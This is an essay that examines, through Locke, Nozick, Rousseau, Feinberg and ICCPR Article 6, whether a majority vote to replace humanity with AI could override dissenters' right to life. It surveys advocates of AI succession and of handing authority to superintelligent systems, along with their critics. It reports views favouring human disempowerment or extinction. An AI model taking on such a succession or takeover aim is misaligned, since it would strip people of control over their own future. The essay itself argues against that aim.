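# The right to life and majority votes to replace humanity with AI

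## What would a vote to replace humanity decide, and what is a right to life?

AI succession is the idea that artificial minds should take humanity's place, or inevitably will. The right to life is each person's claim not to be wrongfully killed and, on wider readings, to be protected from threats to life. Natural-rights philosophers such as John Locke hold that people have this right whatever their government decides. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty that most states have joined, sets it out in law. The two ideas would conflict if a majority voted for replacement, meaning a process that leaves artificial minds in existence and humans either extinct or no longer in control of their own future.

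In a hypothetical vote, every adult in the world has a ballot, the count is honest, and 70% favour replacement while 30% oppose it. The dissenters are the people who voted no and anyone who voted yes but later refuses to take part. Children cannot vote, though their lives are also at stake.

The 70% figure is hypothetical, chosen to give replacement the strongest possible democratic case. No poll suggests that 70% of people want AI to replace humanity. If a dissenter's right to life holds against 70% of humanity after a fair vote, it surely also holds against a company or government that acts without asking anyone.

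### Six plans that might be on the ballot

"Replacement" is too vague to vote on, because the 70% could have approved any of six plans, and a living dissenter would fare very differently under each.

- Under a killing plan, officials put living people to death, dissenters included. The dissenter dies by someone's deliberate act, on a date that the majority or its agents chose.
- Under a compulsory uploading plan, the authorities copy every person's mind to a computer in a process that destroys the body. The dissenter's body dies, and whether the dissenter dies with it depends on whether the copy is the same person.
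- Under a withdrawal plan, nobody attacks the dissenter, but the food, energy, care or income that he or she needs goes elsewhere. Death may come in weeks or in years, or not at all if the dissenter finds another way to live.
- Under a last-generation plan, living people complete their natural lives and no more are born. The dissenter dies of ordinary causes at an ordinary age, in a world that has run out of children.
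- Under a handover plan, AI government replaces human government and humans stay alive and safe. The dissenter loses any share in deciding the future and need not lose a day of life.
- Under a risky-build plan, the majority builds a successor AI that has some probability of killing everyone. The dissenter may come to no harm, or may die alongside the people who voted yes.

Withdrawal and handover are easy to confuse because both leave humans without power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a distinction from earlier work by Bales between incapacitation, which is the loss of people's power to acquire desirable things, and disenfranchisement, which is the loss of the leading role in determining humanity's future. A dissenter under a handover plan is disenfranchised but may still have plenty to eat, while a dissenter under a withdrawal plan is incapacitated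 and loses the power to acquire desirable things, including food.

Voters might not know which plan they were choosing. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who counts digital descendants as "human" can promise to prevent human extinction and mean only the final kind. So if a ballot asked whether humanity should "continue in a new form", a large majority could vote yes even though they would never have voted for the end of *Homo sapiens*.

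The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* calls extinction "benign" if the individuals who made up humanity carried on as members of a posthuman species, and "malignant" if they did not. Whether compulsory uploading would be benign therefore depends on whether people survive it. Torres thinks nobody does, because a program can run in France and in China at once and a self cannot be in two places. They also cite the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who regards pressing the upload button as a technologically sophisticated suicide. The argument from duplication is rather hasty. A philosopher who thinks that survival consists in a continuous chain of memories, beliefs and desires will answer that the chain continues in the copy, and will treat duplicates as a puzzle to solve. But a dissenter who shares Pigliucci's view has good reason to regard compulsory uploading as a plan to kill people.

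### Who wants succession, and who opposes it

The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in 1988 that replacing humans with artificial successors could be desirable, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested the same in 1994. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, now campaigns for what he calls a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining this as an entity with more capability, intelligence, capacity to survive and moral value than all of humanity. Torres quotes another version of the definition, in which the successor is an intelligence so good that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government". This version seems to describe a transfer of control, and it leaves open what would happen to humans afterwards.

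Faggella hosts a podcast series on how to define and create such a successor. He titled his episode with the cosmologist Martin Rees *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, which is typical of the series. He also organised two symposia in 2025. The first, in a San Francisco mansion in June, drew AI founders and researchers from all the top Western laboratories, by his account. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended the second, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told that audience that humanity carries the flame of consciousness and may not be its best carrier.

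His guests disagreed about what should follow. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, since AI systems have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Others hoped for radical life extension and, eventually, uploading. Because the guests were invited and most spoke on condition of anonymity, the evening is good evidence that succession has adherents in influential places, but not of how many. Samuel thinks the view is no longer fringe. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place, but does not think the position is common.

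Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues from inevitability. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he set out four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level and will reach superintelligence.
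4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks it follows that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans will come. In *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February 2026, he urges people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (Sutton, 2026).

The fourth step is debatable, but even if all four hold, they only support a prediction about who will have power. They don't justify doing anything to anyone, and Sutton doesn't claim they do. Near the end of the interview, he says that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people" and calls this point very important, which supports the dissenters' case.

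Most advocates do not propose killing anyone. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, does write that we should "engineer our extinction", because artificial creatures could have better lives with the same resources. But he proposes that people choose to have artificial children instead of natural ones, so his is a last-generation plan. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them; they want AI successors only as a fallback if a catastrophe brings humanity close to extinction. Many technologists who look forward to a posthuman future reject separate AI successors. According to Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, they want posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. The laboratory researcher at the New York symposium is a harder case. Being content with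 an outcome is different from proposing to bring it about, but that difference would hardly reassure a dissenter.

Few advocates propose a referendum either. Sutton's first step is, in effect, to deny that humanity could settle the matter together, and Faggella's test asks what "you" would prefer, as if each reader were deciding alone.

More people support handover than extinction. Teslo describes handover as a common idea of success among people who build AI, and finds it hard to see what part the consent of most of humanity plays in it. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) cites Teslo's informal estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes it.

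The AI companies publicly disagree about the question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic have come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson answered that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta have both spoken against handover. Williams does not believe Amodei's disavowal of handover, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Mowshowitz criticizes the whole industry, arguing that most of its leaders know people do not want handover and that none of them has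 a better plan for superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a manifesto against succession. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace" and of an influential fringe that would alter or replace humanity. The signatories hold that human control is non-negotiable. They would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it, and they want decisions about how AI transforms society to have democratic support.

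One of their principles calls for democratic support, which the 70% have given. Another forbids AI development that would irreversibly limit humanity's agency over its future, which a handover plan would certainly do. The principles therefore conflict when a majority supports such a plan. None of them mentions the right to life. They protect humanity's collective control over its future, but a person in the outvoted 30% may need a right that he or she holds individually.

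### Claims, powers and immunities

It is easier to see what that person holds using the vocabulary of Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist who broke rights down into simple elements. His analysis is by far the most widely followed account of the form of rights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*. Three of the elements matter most for the vote, and the example of a computer, from the same encyclopedia's *Rights* (2005), is enough to explain them.

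Suppose you own a laptop. You have a claim that your neighbour not use it, which means he owes you a duty not to use it. In general, A has a claim that B do something, or refrain from it, if and only if B owes A a duty to do so. You also have a power, which is the ability to change someone's rights and duties. If you tell your neighbour he can use the laptop, you release him from his duty, which is called a waiver. Finally, you have an immunity, which means your neighbour lacks the power to change your claim. He could take the laptop while you are out, but he can't make that permissible by announcing that it is. Even if the whole street voted to share your laptop, your neighbours would still owe you the same duty.

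The same reasoning applies to a life as to the laptop. The dissenter has a claim that others not kill him or her, so each of the others has a duty not to. A plan to kill the dissenter is permissible only if something removes that duty. The dissenter could remove it by waiving the claim, if people can waive the right to life at all, but a dissenter by definition refuses. The 70% may be able to waive their own claims, but the duties owed to the other 30% would remain. The majority would therefore need a power to cancel other people's claims by voting, and if the dissenter has an immunity against the majority, it has no such power.

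If the dissenter has a claim not to be killed, others must not kill them, and if they also have an immunity, no vote can remove that claim. Almost everyone grants the claim, so much of the disagreement about the 70/30 vote concerns the immunity. The immunity needs a separate argument, because accepting that others may not kill the dissenter doesn't establish that they still may not after passing a law that allows it.

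Your immunity protects your laptop against people on the street, but it has gaps against the state. The police, for example, may seize the laptop as evidence in a criminal case. Supporters of the killing plan will say that 70% of humanity is much more like the state than like people on the street. But Locke argued that even a government cannot have arbitrary power over life, because no individual has such a power to give it.

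### Negative rights, positive rights and constraints

A negative right entitles its holder to non-interference, and the standard example is the right not to be assaulted. A positive right entitles its holder to some good or service, and the standard example is a right to welfare assistance. A plan to kill people clearly interferes with a dissenter. A plan to withdraw food or care may not interfere at all, so the dissenter's complaint may have to rest on a positive right to receive them.

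Some philosophers doubt that natural positive rights exist, a worry that goes back to Onora O'Neill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, where there are no hospitals or health services, no one in particular has the duty to fulfil a right to health care, whereas everyone already has a duty to respect a right against assault. Others reply that the need behind a positive right can be just as urgent. The contrast also shrinks when rights have to be enforced. A dissenter whose neighbours have voted for his or her death needs police and courts, which somebody has to pay for, so even the right not to be killed requires provision to be effective.

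A constraint is a limit on what may be done to a person even when doing it would produce a better result. The usual example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out the organs. Most people think the surgeon must not do it. Constraints matter to the vote because the majority could defend its decision in two ways. It could argue that it won, and an immunity is enough to answer that. It could also argue that the world would be better with the successors in it, perhaps because their lives would be worth more than human lives, and only a constraint can answer that. Philosophers disagree about whether constraints still hold when the stakes are high enough, and advocates of succession tend to think the stakes are very high.

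### May the majority kill a dissenter, and may a dissenter stop the plan?

Answering the first of these questions does not settle the second, though people often merge them. If a patient refuses an operation, the surgeon must not perform it, but the patient has no say over whether the hospital operates on anyone else.

Nobody proposes to kill dissenters under the handover plan, so a claim not to be killed gives them no obvious grounds for stopping it, even if they badly want to. They would have to appeal to something else, such as a right to take part in government. The last-generation plan is similar, at least if people stop having children by choice.

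The questions are harder to separate when replacement involves killing or compulsory uploading. If the 70% went ahead with volunteers and left the other 30% alone, humans would still exist and some of them would have children. As long as those humans went on deciding their own future, humanity would not have been replaced, even though the dissenters had no veto over what the volunteers did with themselves.

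The builders of a risky AI cannot expose only the 70% who favor building it to the danger, because an AI that killed everyone would also kill the 30% who dissent. If dissenters have a right that others not impose this risk on them, the only way to respect that right is not to build the AI.

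## Can a majority gain the power to kill those who vote against it?

John Locke defended majority rule but held that no majority could acquire arbitrary power over anyone's life. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he derives both conclusions from the idea that a government has only the powers its members gave it. So if supporters of a killing plan appeal to Locke for the authority of their 70% majority, they also have to accept his limit on that authority.

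### Locke's argument in six steps

Locke spread the argument over several chapters. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Section 95: People are by nature free, equal and independent, and nobody comes under political power without consenting to it.
2. Sections 96 to 98: People who agree to form a community also agree to let the majority act for all of them.
3. Section 99: They give the majority only the power it needs for the purposes they united for.
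4. Section 135: Nobody can transfer more power than he has.
5. Sections 6, 23 and 135: Nobody has arbitrary power over his own life or over anyone else's.
6. Section 135: A legislature has only the joint power of its members, so it has no arbitrary power over their lives.

The reason for step 2 is practical. Locke points out that illness and business keep people away from assemblies, and that those who do attend have different opinions and interests, so a community that needed everyone's consent would not survive its first day. That is a good reason to let 70% decide about taxes or roads, but not a good reason to let them kill the other 30%, because a community can act without killing its minority.

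Step 5 is limited to "arbitrary" power because Locke did not think that killing was always wrong. He held that in the state of nature, meaning life without government, people may punish those who attack others. They can hand this power to a government, which may then execute murderers. A murderer forfeits his life, meaning that he loses his right to it through his own fault. Arbitrary power would be the power to kill someone who had forfeited nothing, and people forfeit nothing by voting no. The majority could not justify killing them by first making refusal a capital crime, because laws must conform to the law of nature, which Locke says aims above all at preserving mankind.

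Locke writes in section 134 that the law of nature requires people to preserve their society, and to preserve each of its members too where the public good allows. A supporter of the killing plan could argue that the public good now requires the dissenters' deaths. Section 135 makes that reading difficult, because Locke limits the legislature to pursuing the public good and says that a power whose only purpose is preservation can never include a right to destroy the subjects.

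A worldwide referendum has a problem even before step 4, because the majority Locke describes binds people who have joined the same community, and the world's adults have never formed one. Most of the 70% who outvote a dissenter in Peru are strangers in other countries. This objection would not apply if a single country held the vote, or if humanity first set up a world government, but steps 4 to 6 still would.

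### What the argument owes to God

Step 5 rests on theology. In section 6, Locke describes human beings as God's workmanship and property, made to live for as long as God pleases, not as long as other people please. People therefore do not own their lives, and in section 23 he infers that someone who cannot take his own life cannot give another person power over it. Step 1 also relies on theology, since Locke thinks that people are equal unless God has plainly set one above another. Steps 2, 3 and 4 require no religious belief.

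A reader who doesn't share Locke's religion can still accept half of step 5, because almost everyone agrees that no one may kill an innocent neighbour at will. The other half, that people have no such power over their own lives either, is much more controversial. Locke needs this half because, even if other people never had the power to kill a dissenter, the dissenter may have had it and given it to the majority. He relies on God to rule out that possibility.

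Locke had good reason to limit what consent can transfer, because in his theory people consent very easily. He says in section 119 that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to obey its laws. If such consent could give the state power over a person's life, dissenters would have given it that power by using its roads. A secular defender of the dissenters has to explain why tacit consent doesn't do this, either by limiting what consent can transfer or by requiring a far more explicit act.

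Locke writes in section 6 that human beings were not made for one another's uses, as the "inferior ranks of creatures" are for ours. Advocates of succession might reply that humans will rank as low beside the successors as animals now do beside humans. That would be an argument about what the successors may do to people. It would not help the 70%, because they are human beings and have the same rank as the people they want to kill.

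### Nozick's version

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made a version of the argument that does not rely on God. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick 1974) holds that what people may do to one another limits what they may do through a state. States coerce people who never consented, and he thinks this power is legitimate only to the extent that it enforces moral prohibitions that it is permissible to enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that, in his view, individuals' rights come before any social contract and constrain groups and institutions as well as other individuals.

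Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, and contrasts this with making respect for rights the goal itself. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime will kill and burn its way through a town unless the authorities punish somebody, and the only person they can punish is innocent. An official whose goal is to minimize violations of rights will punish the innocent person. An official who accepts a side constraint will refuse, because the constraint applies to his own actions and not to the total number of violations. In the same way, the 70% could not justify killing dissenters by promising that the AI successors would commit fewer murders than humans do.

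Nozick argues that such constraints exist because people are separate. Someone who skips a party to study for an exam also gets the benefit of studying. If a majority kills a dissenter for the good of humanity, the dissenter loses everything and others benefit. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to Nozick, quotes his remark that there are "only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives". The separateness of people explains why it is wrong to treat humanity as one large person who can trade a limb for a longer life. It doesn't prove that people have rights, and a reader who is willing to add up benefits across different people can reject Nozick's starting point. Nozick also leaves open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid a moral catastrophe.

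### Counting the duties

Suppose 70 people in a group of 100 vote for replacement and 30 vote against. Each person has a duty not to kill any of the other 99, which makes 9,900 duties in all. Even if everyone who votes yes waives their own claim not to be killed, only the 6,930 duties owed to supporters lapse. The 2,970 owed to dissenters remain, and 2,100 of these are duties that supporters owe. Each further voter who switches to yes removes only the 99 duties owed to that voter, so at 99 to 1, all 99 supporters still have a duty not to kill the last dissenter.

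Essential Scholars similarly argues that if Smith may not violate Jones's rights, neither may a large group that Smith belongs to or even leads.

A reasonable objection to this is that groups often have powers that none of their members has. A legislature can require everyone to drive on the left, which no driver can do alone, and a court can imprison a thief when the thief's neighbours cannot. A follower of Nozick can answer that the court enforces a prohibition on theft that people already had a right to enforce, and that the traffic rule settles how drivers are to carry out their existing duty not to endanger one another. Neither power cancels anyone's claim not to be killed. Perhaps some other collective power could, but its defenders would have to explain where it comes from, and citing the number of votes would not be enough.

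A utilitarian would answer instead that a state needs no consent and is legitimate if it produces more well-being than the alternatives. But then the referendum hardly matters. If the benefits of replacement could justify killing the 30% of humanity who voted against it, they could also justify killing the opponents if they were 70%.

### Rousseau and the conditional gift

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that the argument about transfer put the question badly. In *The Right of Life and Death*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he starts from everyone's right to risk his life in order to preserve it. Nobody accuses a man of suicide for jumping out of a window to escape a fire. People make the social contract to stay alive, and anyone who wants that end must accept the means, which include some risks and even some losses. Citizens therefore don't need a power to destroy themselves in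 order to give the state a power over their lives, because their right to run risks is enough.

He concludes that the citizen is no longer the judge of the dangers that the law requires him to face. When the ruler tells him that the state needs his death, he ought to die, because he has lived in security on that condition and his life has become a conditional gift from the state. The 70% who support the killing plan could use this reasoning to argue that the dissenters have benefited from police, hospitals and harvests for decades and now owe their lives in return.

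But Rousseau's contract exists to preserve the people who made it. He can ask a citizen to accept some danger because the arrangement makes that citizen safer overall, just as jumping makes the man in the burning house safer. A plan to put everyone to death makes no citizen safer. That remains true even if humanity lives on in its successors, as some advocates say it will, because the successors are not parties to the contract.

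A later passage in the chapter is more dangerous for dissenters. Rousseau argues that a criminal ceases to be a member of the state, which may exile him or kill him as a public enemy. If replacement became law, everyone who refused to take part would be breaking it, and the majority could call them all enemies. Rousseau adds that the state has no right to kill anyone it can leave alive without danger. That rule would seem to protect people who only want to go on living, but a majority could describe their resistance to the plan as a danger in itself. Rousseau gives them no independent judge to appeal to, which leaves them less protected than they would be under Locke's theory.

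### The soldier and the sergeant

Conscription is a harder case for Locke because he accepts that a state may send innocent people to their probable deaths. If a majority may draft a dissenter into an army, supporters of replacing humanity with AI will ask why it may not draft the same person into that programme.

Locke argues in section 139 that even absolute power is limited by its purpose. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general can hang him for disobeying, yet neither can take a penny of the soldier's money. They have absolute power over his life in order to preserve the army and, with it, the whole commonwealth. Taking his money does not serve that purpose, so they have no power to do it.

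By this test, killing dissenters is more like taking a soldier's penny than like ordering him to charge a cannon. Commanders who order a charge would be glad if every soldier came back, and their army would be just as sure to win, but a plan to kill dissenters fails if the dissenters survive.

Accepting this answer, though, means accepting that a government may knowingly send an innocent person to almost certain death in order to preserve others. The answer therefore doesn't rule out every power of a majority to cause death. A majority that believed only a successor AI could save most people from some worse danger might use the argument for conscription, but it would have to show that the danger was real and that the dissenters' deaths were necessary to avert it. Advocates who want AI successors because they think the successors would be better than humans can't make that argument, since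 nobody's preservation depends on replacing humanity for that reason.

Some libertarians would reject the comparison because they think the draft itself is wrong and so sets no precedent. Vallentyne argues in *Libertarianism, Self-Ownership and Consensual Killing* that adults fully own themselves, and that it would be wrong to force medical experiments on one person even to eliminate a disease that might spread widely. Someone who believes this will probably object to the draft too.

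### Bentham's denial and Hobbes's exception

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the founder of utilitarianism, thought that there were no natural rights. In his view, rights come from laws, and a reason for wishing that people had a right is not itself a right, just as hunger is not bread. He called the idea of natural rights that no government can abolish "nonsense upon stilts". If he was correct, dissenters have a right to life only as long as the law provides one, and a majority that repeals the law removes the right.

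Vallentyne replies to sceptics that rights in Hohfeld's sense are not mysterious, since anyone who believes in duties to particular people already believes in such rights. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg goes further in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). He holds that his moral right to life would exist even in a country with no law against homicide, and would give him a powerful claim on the legislature to pass one. If so, a majority could not satisfy its duties by repealing the murder laws and letting private individuals do the killing.

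A follower of Bentham can resist both replies by denying that we owe duties *to* anyone and saying only that some acts produce more happiness than others. On this view, the 70% could repeal a legal right, but their vote would not settle whether they should kill the dissenters. That would still depend on the consequences, including the fear of everybody who might be in the next minority.

Thomas Hobbes gave governments much more power than Locke did, but he too made an exception for the person about to die. As Feinberg explains Hobbes's reasoning, people form a state for their security, so no sane person would bargain away the liberty to defend his own life. Feinberg stresses that a liberty is only the absence of a duty. A prisoner sentenced to death has no duty to cooperate with the executioner, but the executioner also has a liberty, and indeed a duty, to carry out the sentence. In Hobbes's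 theory, a dissenter would therefore have no duty to die, but also no claim that the majority refrain from killing him.

Locke provides that claim, because he holds that a government that attacks its people without authority wrongs them. In section 155 he says that it puts itself in a state of war with them, and that they may meet force with force. He and Hobbes were both writing about people whom someone is actually trying to kill. Voting or arguing for succession is not an attack on anyone, and neither theory would excuse violence against people for doing so.

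### May supporters give up their own lives?

Even if the majority left the dissenters alone and killed, or destructively uploaded, only the people who asked for it, Locke would forbid it. Locke says in section 6 that people have no liberty to destroy themselves and must not wilfully quit the station where God has put them. The same section makes an exception where "some nobler use than its bare preservation calls for it", but this seems to apply to the creatures a person owns, such as cattle, and not to the person. A supporter who thinks that making way for a better mind is a nobler use therefore probably can't rely on the exception.

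Vallentyne doubts that God exists, and argues that God would not own us even if he did. Even if creators generally own what they make, they don't own a creature that can feel and choose for itself. Parents don't own their grown children, and a scientist who built a sentient, autonomous robot would not own it. Since adults own themselves, they may let others kill them if their consent is valid, which for Vallentyne means reasonably free, reflective and well informed. He admits that he has no theoretically satisfying reply to the objection that a person exists over time, so the wishes of the future self should count as well, and this is a significant gap when the choice is irreversible.

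Between these positions, Feinberg tries to reconcile a right to die with the American founders' belief that the right to life is inalienable by distinguishing between waiving a right and relinquishing it. If you invite a stranger onto your land, you waive your right to keep him off, but you can ask him to leave tomorrow. If you could sell yourself into slavery, you would relinquish your right to liberty and could not get it back by changing your mind. On his reading, you cannot relinquish an inalienable right, but you may still waive it. A dying patient can therefore release a doctor from the duty not to kill, whether or not the law permits assisted dying. The patient keeps the right to life by remaining free to withdraw that permission.

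Feinberg describes two rival views. A paternalist thinks that the right to life resembles a child's right to schooling, which the child also has a duty to take up. An extreme antipaternalist thinks that adults can give up even their right to life if the choice is fully voluntary, though Feinberg suspects that no one can reliably tell whether it is. Wolfe (2018) also disagrees with Feinberg, claiming that the most plausible argument from the Declaration of Independence is against euthanasia and that the word "unalienable" decides the matter.

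A supporter who voted yes in March might want to live in June, and his or her fate could then depend on whether a yes vote can be withdrawn. Feinberg imagines an ancient spring ritual in which men who choose to take part hunt one another in a forest for an hour, and nobody can withdraw until the hour is up. If a yes vote worked like that, the supporter could not take it back in June. If it worked like a living will, an advance instruction about medical care that its author can cancel, the supporter could refuse and become a dissenter, and others would have to spare him or her. Feinberg models voluntary euthanasia on the living will. He would also let the state ban the ritual, partly because men who face disgrace for staying out may not really be volunteers. Some supporters might be under similar pressure in a society where 70% had just voted for replacement.

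Feinberg also points out that the traditional word for a right the state cannot remove is "indefeasible", though people often use "inalienable" to mean this. Most natural-rights theorists of the founders' era did not think natural rights were indefeasible. A dissenter needs a right that is indefeasible at least against a vote. Locke derives it from inalienability, because citizens who cannot give their lives away cannot have given them to the state. A secular defender can say more simply that the dissenters could have given up their claims but have not.

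### Nobody can waive someone else's claim

These philosophers disagree about what supporters may do with their own lives, but none of their theories allows a supporter to waive a dissenter's claim.

A referendum would be a strange way to collect waivers of the right to life. If 70% voted yes in a secret ballot, officials would not know which people had done so, and therefore whom they had permission to kill. A vote for replacement also expresses an opinion about what should happen to everyone, which is different from telling somebody "you may kill me". Officials who wanted real volunteers would have to ask people individually, which would make the vote unnecessary.

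Children have no vote, and parents cannot vote to give up their children's lives. Locke argues in section 116 that a father's promises bind him but cannot bind his children. In section 118 he adds that a child is born a subject of no government and is free to choose one on reaching the age of discretion. Vallentyne argues instead that an adult's rights protect the adult's choices, so the adult can waive them. Young children cannot yet choose in the way that matters, so their rights protect their well-being, and neither the child's consent nor a parent's removes that protection. He says the same of adults who have lost the capacity to choose.

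Even a unanimous vote would not authorise a plan to kill everyone. If every adult in the world waived their claim not to be killed, the adults would still owe each child a duty not to kill them.

Parents consent to surgery on their children, and a parent who believed in uploading could say that uploading a child is the same sort of decision, made for the child's benefit. The comparison has some force only if the child would survive the process, and philosophers disagree about whether the child would. It would be sensible to wait until the child is old enough to decide, since a healthy child would lose very little by waiting.

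### Being spared and having a veto

If all these arguments succeed, a dissenter has a right to be spared, but not yet a right to stop the volunteers. Vallentyne thinks nobody may forcibly prevent a killing to which an adult has validly consented, because the force would violate that adult's rights. Objectors may refuse to take part, decline to sell or lend what the others need, and try to talk them out of it. So a dissenting engineer could refuse to build the uploading machines, and a dissenting landowner could refuse to house the machines, but neither could lock the volunteers out of a clinic they had built for themselves.

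There may be other grounds for stopping the volunteers. Feinberg thinks that most people in normal circumstances have a duty not to kill themselves, because others depend on them. He would let the state forbid the spring ritual even to willing participants, since it would leave large numbers of widows and orphans and deprive the public of many members. If 70% of the world's nurses and farmers departed in the same week, the people who remained would have a serious complaint about being abandoned, but a right not to be killed doesn't by itself oblige anyone to stay.

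Locke's theory gives dissenters more grounds to object to a handover plan. In section 141, Locke says that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, so no parliament could give that power to an AI. The people can choose a new form of government, which might allow a handover by referendum. But in section 149, Locke denies that any person or society has the power to surrender its preservation to another's absolute will. So a majority could perhaps appoint an AI to govern under settled laws, if the people could dismiss it, but could not give it absolute power over everyone. This limit on a political community's powers would hold even if the AI never harmed anyone.

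## What does Article 6 of the ICCPR forbid, whatever the vote?

In Article 6 of the ICCPR, most of the world's governments have promised not to take life arbitrarily, and a treaty they have joined is harder for them to ignore than Locke's argument. A plan to kill people would break that promise even if 70% of voters had approved it, because a killing can be arbitrary even when national law permits it.

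### The text and its interpreters

Under Article 6(1) of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), every human being has "the inherent right to life", the law must protect this right, and no one shall be "arbitrarily deprived of his life." Since the right belongs to human beings, artificial successors do not have it, however valuable their lives may be.

The Covenant binds the states that have joined it, which numbered 175 on 30 April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). Each must refrain from arbitrary killing and must also protect people from killers who do not work for the state.

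The Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts elected by the member states, monitors the treaty. It examines the reports that governments must submit on their own conduct, and it hears complaints from individuals if the state concerned has accepted a separate protocol. It also publishes General Comments, which explain how it interprets the treaty. *General comment No. 36*, from 2018, covers Article 6 and contains the test that a plan to kill people would have to pass.

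General Comments do not bind states as the treaty does. In 2010, in a case that Guinea brought against the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that it did not have to follow the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but should give it great weight. In a later case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the court departed from a different committee's reading of the treaty that committee oversees. But its 2025 opinion on climate change relied on UN human rights bodies' findings about the right to life, according to a post from Columbia Law School. National courts vary widely in how they treat these findings. *Giving due consideration*, a study of their practice, notes that the legal basis for any duty to consider the findings is still in dispute.

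Even if a government rejects the Committee's test, the treaty itself counts against reading "arbitrarily" as simply "without legal authority", which would let a referendum permit any killing by changing the law. Article 6(2) allows countries that still have the death penalty to use it only for the most serious crimes, and only after a final judgment by a competent court. Those limits would have no purpose if every killing that national law permitted were acceptable.

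### Putting the killing plan to the test

Suppose one of the 175 countries holds an honest referendum, and 70% of voters approve a law requiring officials to kill every resident by the end of the year.

The Human Rights Committee requires any killing by the state to have a basis in law, and the law must define the grounds precisely. A law to replace humanity with AI could meet both requirements, because it specifies who will die, when, and who will kill them. But a majority vote can provide only this legal basis. In paragraph 12 of General Comment No. 36, the Committee adds that a killing may be "authorized by domestic law and still be arbitrary". It also considers whether the killing is just, reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and whether the victim had due process.

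The law does not meet the necessity requirement. Under the same paragraph, intentional killing is permissible only if it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. The dissenters may be an obstacle to the plan, but they are not threatening anyone's life.

Supporters could not justify replacement by arguing that humans will destroy themselves in a war sooner or later, and that replacement would at least leave something behind. A war at some unknown date is not imminent, and killing everyone now would not protect anyone from it. The risk that dissenters could sabotage the computers on which the successors run would not justify killing everyone either. If a saboteur put human lives in immediate danger, the police might be justified in shooting him as a last resort, but the Committee allows such force only against the attacker, so they could not kill anyone else.

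Paragraph 61 also protects dissenters against discrimination. The Committee regards any killing that discriminates, including by political opinion, as automatically arbitrary, so a law that killed only the people who voted no would be arbitrary. A law that killed everyone would not discriminate in this way, but it would still fail the requirement of necessity, because killing the supporters as well does not make the dissenters' deaths necessary.

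Locke would not let a majority get round his limits by making refusal a capital crime. The Committee's rules on the death penalty also prevent this, for several reasons:

- Countries that retain the death penalty may use it only for crimes that involve intentional killing.
- They may not extend it to an offence that did not carry it when they joined the Covenant.
- They may never use it for conduct that the Covenant forbids them to criminalise, such as founding an opposition group.
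- They may not apply it to acts that came before the law, so nobody could die for having voted no in the referendum itself.
- Judges must be free to consider each offender's circumstances, which rules out an automatic sentence for all dissenters.
- Nobody may receive it for a crime committed before the age of 18.

A government that authorised a private company to use lethal force would remain responsible for the deaths. It also could not repeal its murder laws and let others kill, because the Committee requires states to have effective criminal prohibitions on homicide. People therefore have a legal claim to such laws, as well as the moral claim that Feinberg defended. An amnesty for the killers would generally violate the treaty too.

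Compulsory uploading is a harder case because its supporters would deny that anybody dies. A court might not have to decide whether they are right, because Article 7 of the Covenant forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent, and the first compulsory uploads would surely be experiments.

### Emergencies, reservations and exceptions

Article 4(1) lets a government suspend some of its obligations during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Article 4(2) lists the rights that it may not suspend even then, known as non-derogable rights, and they include the right to life. A government would also struggle to justify declaring such an emergency in order to end the life of the nation.

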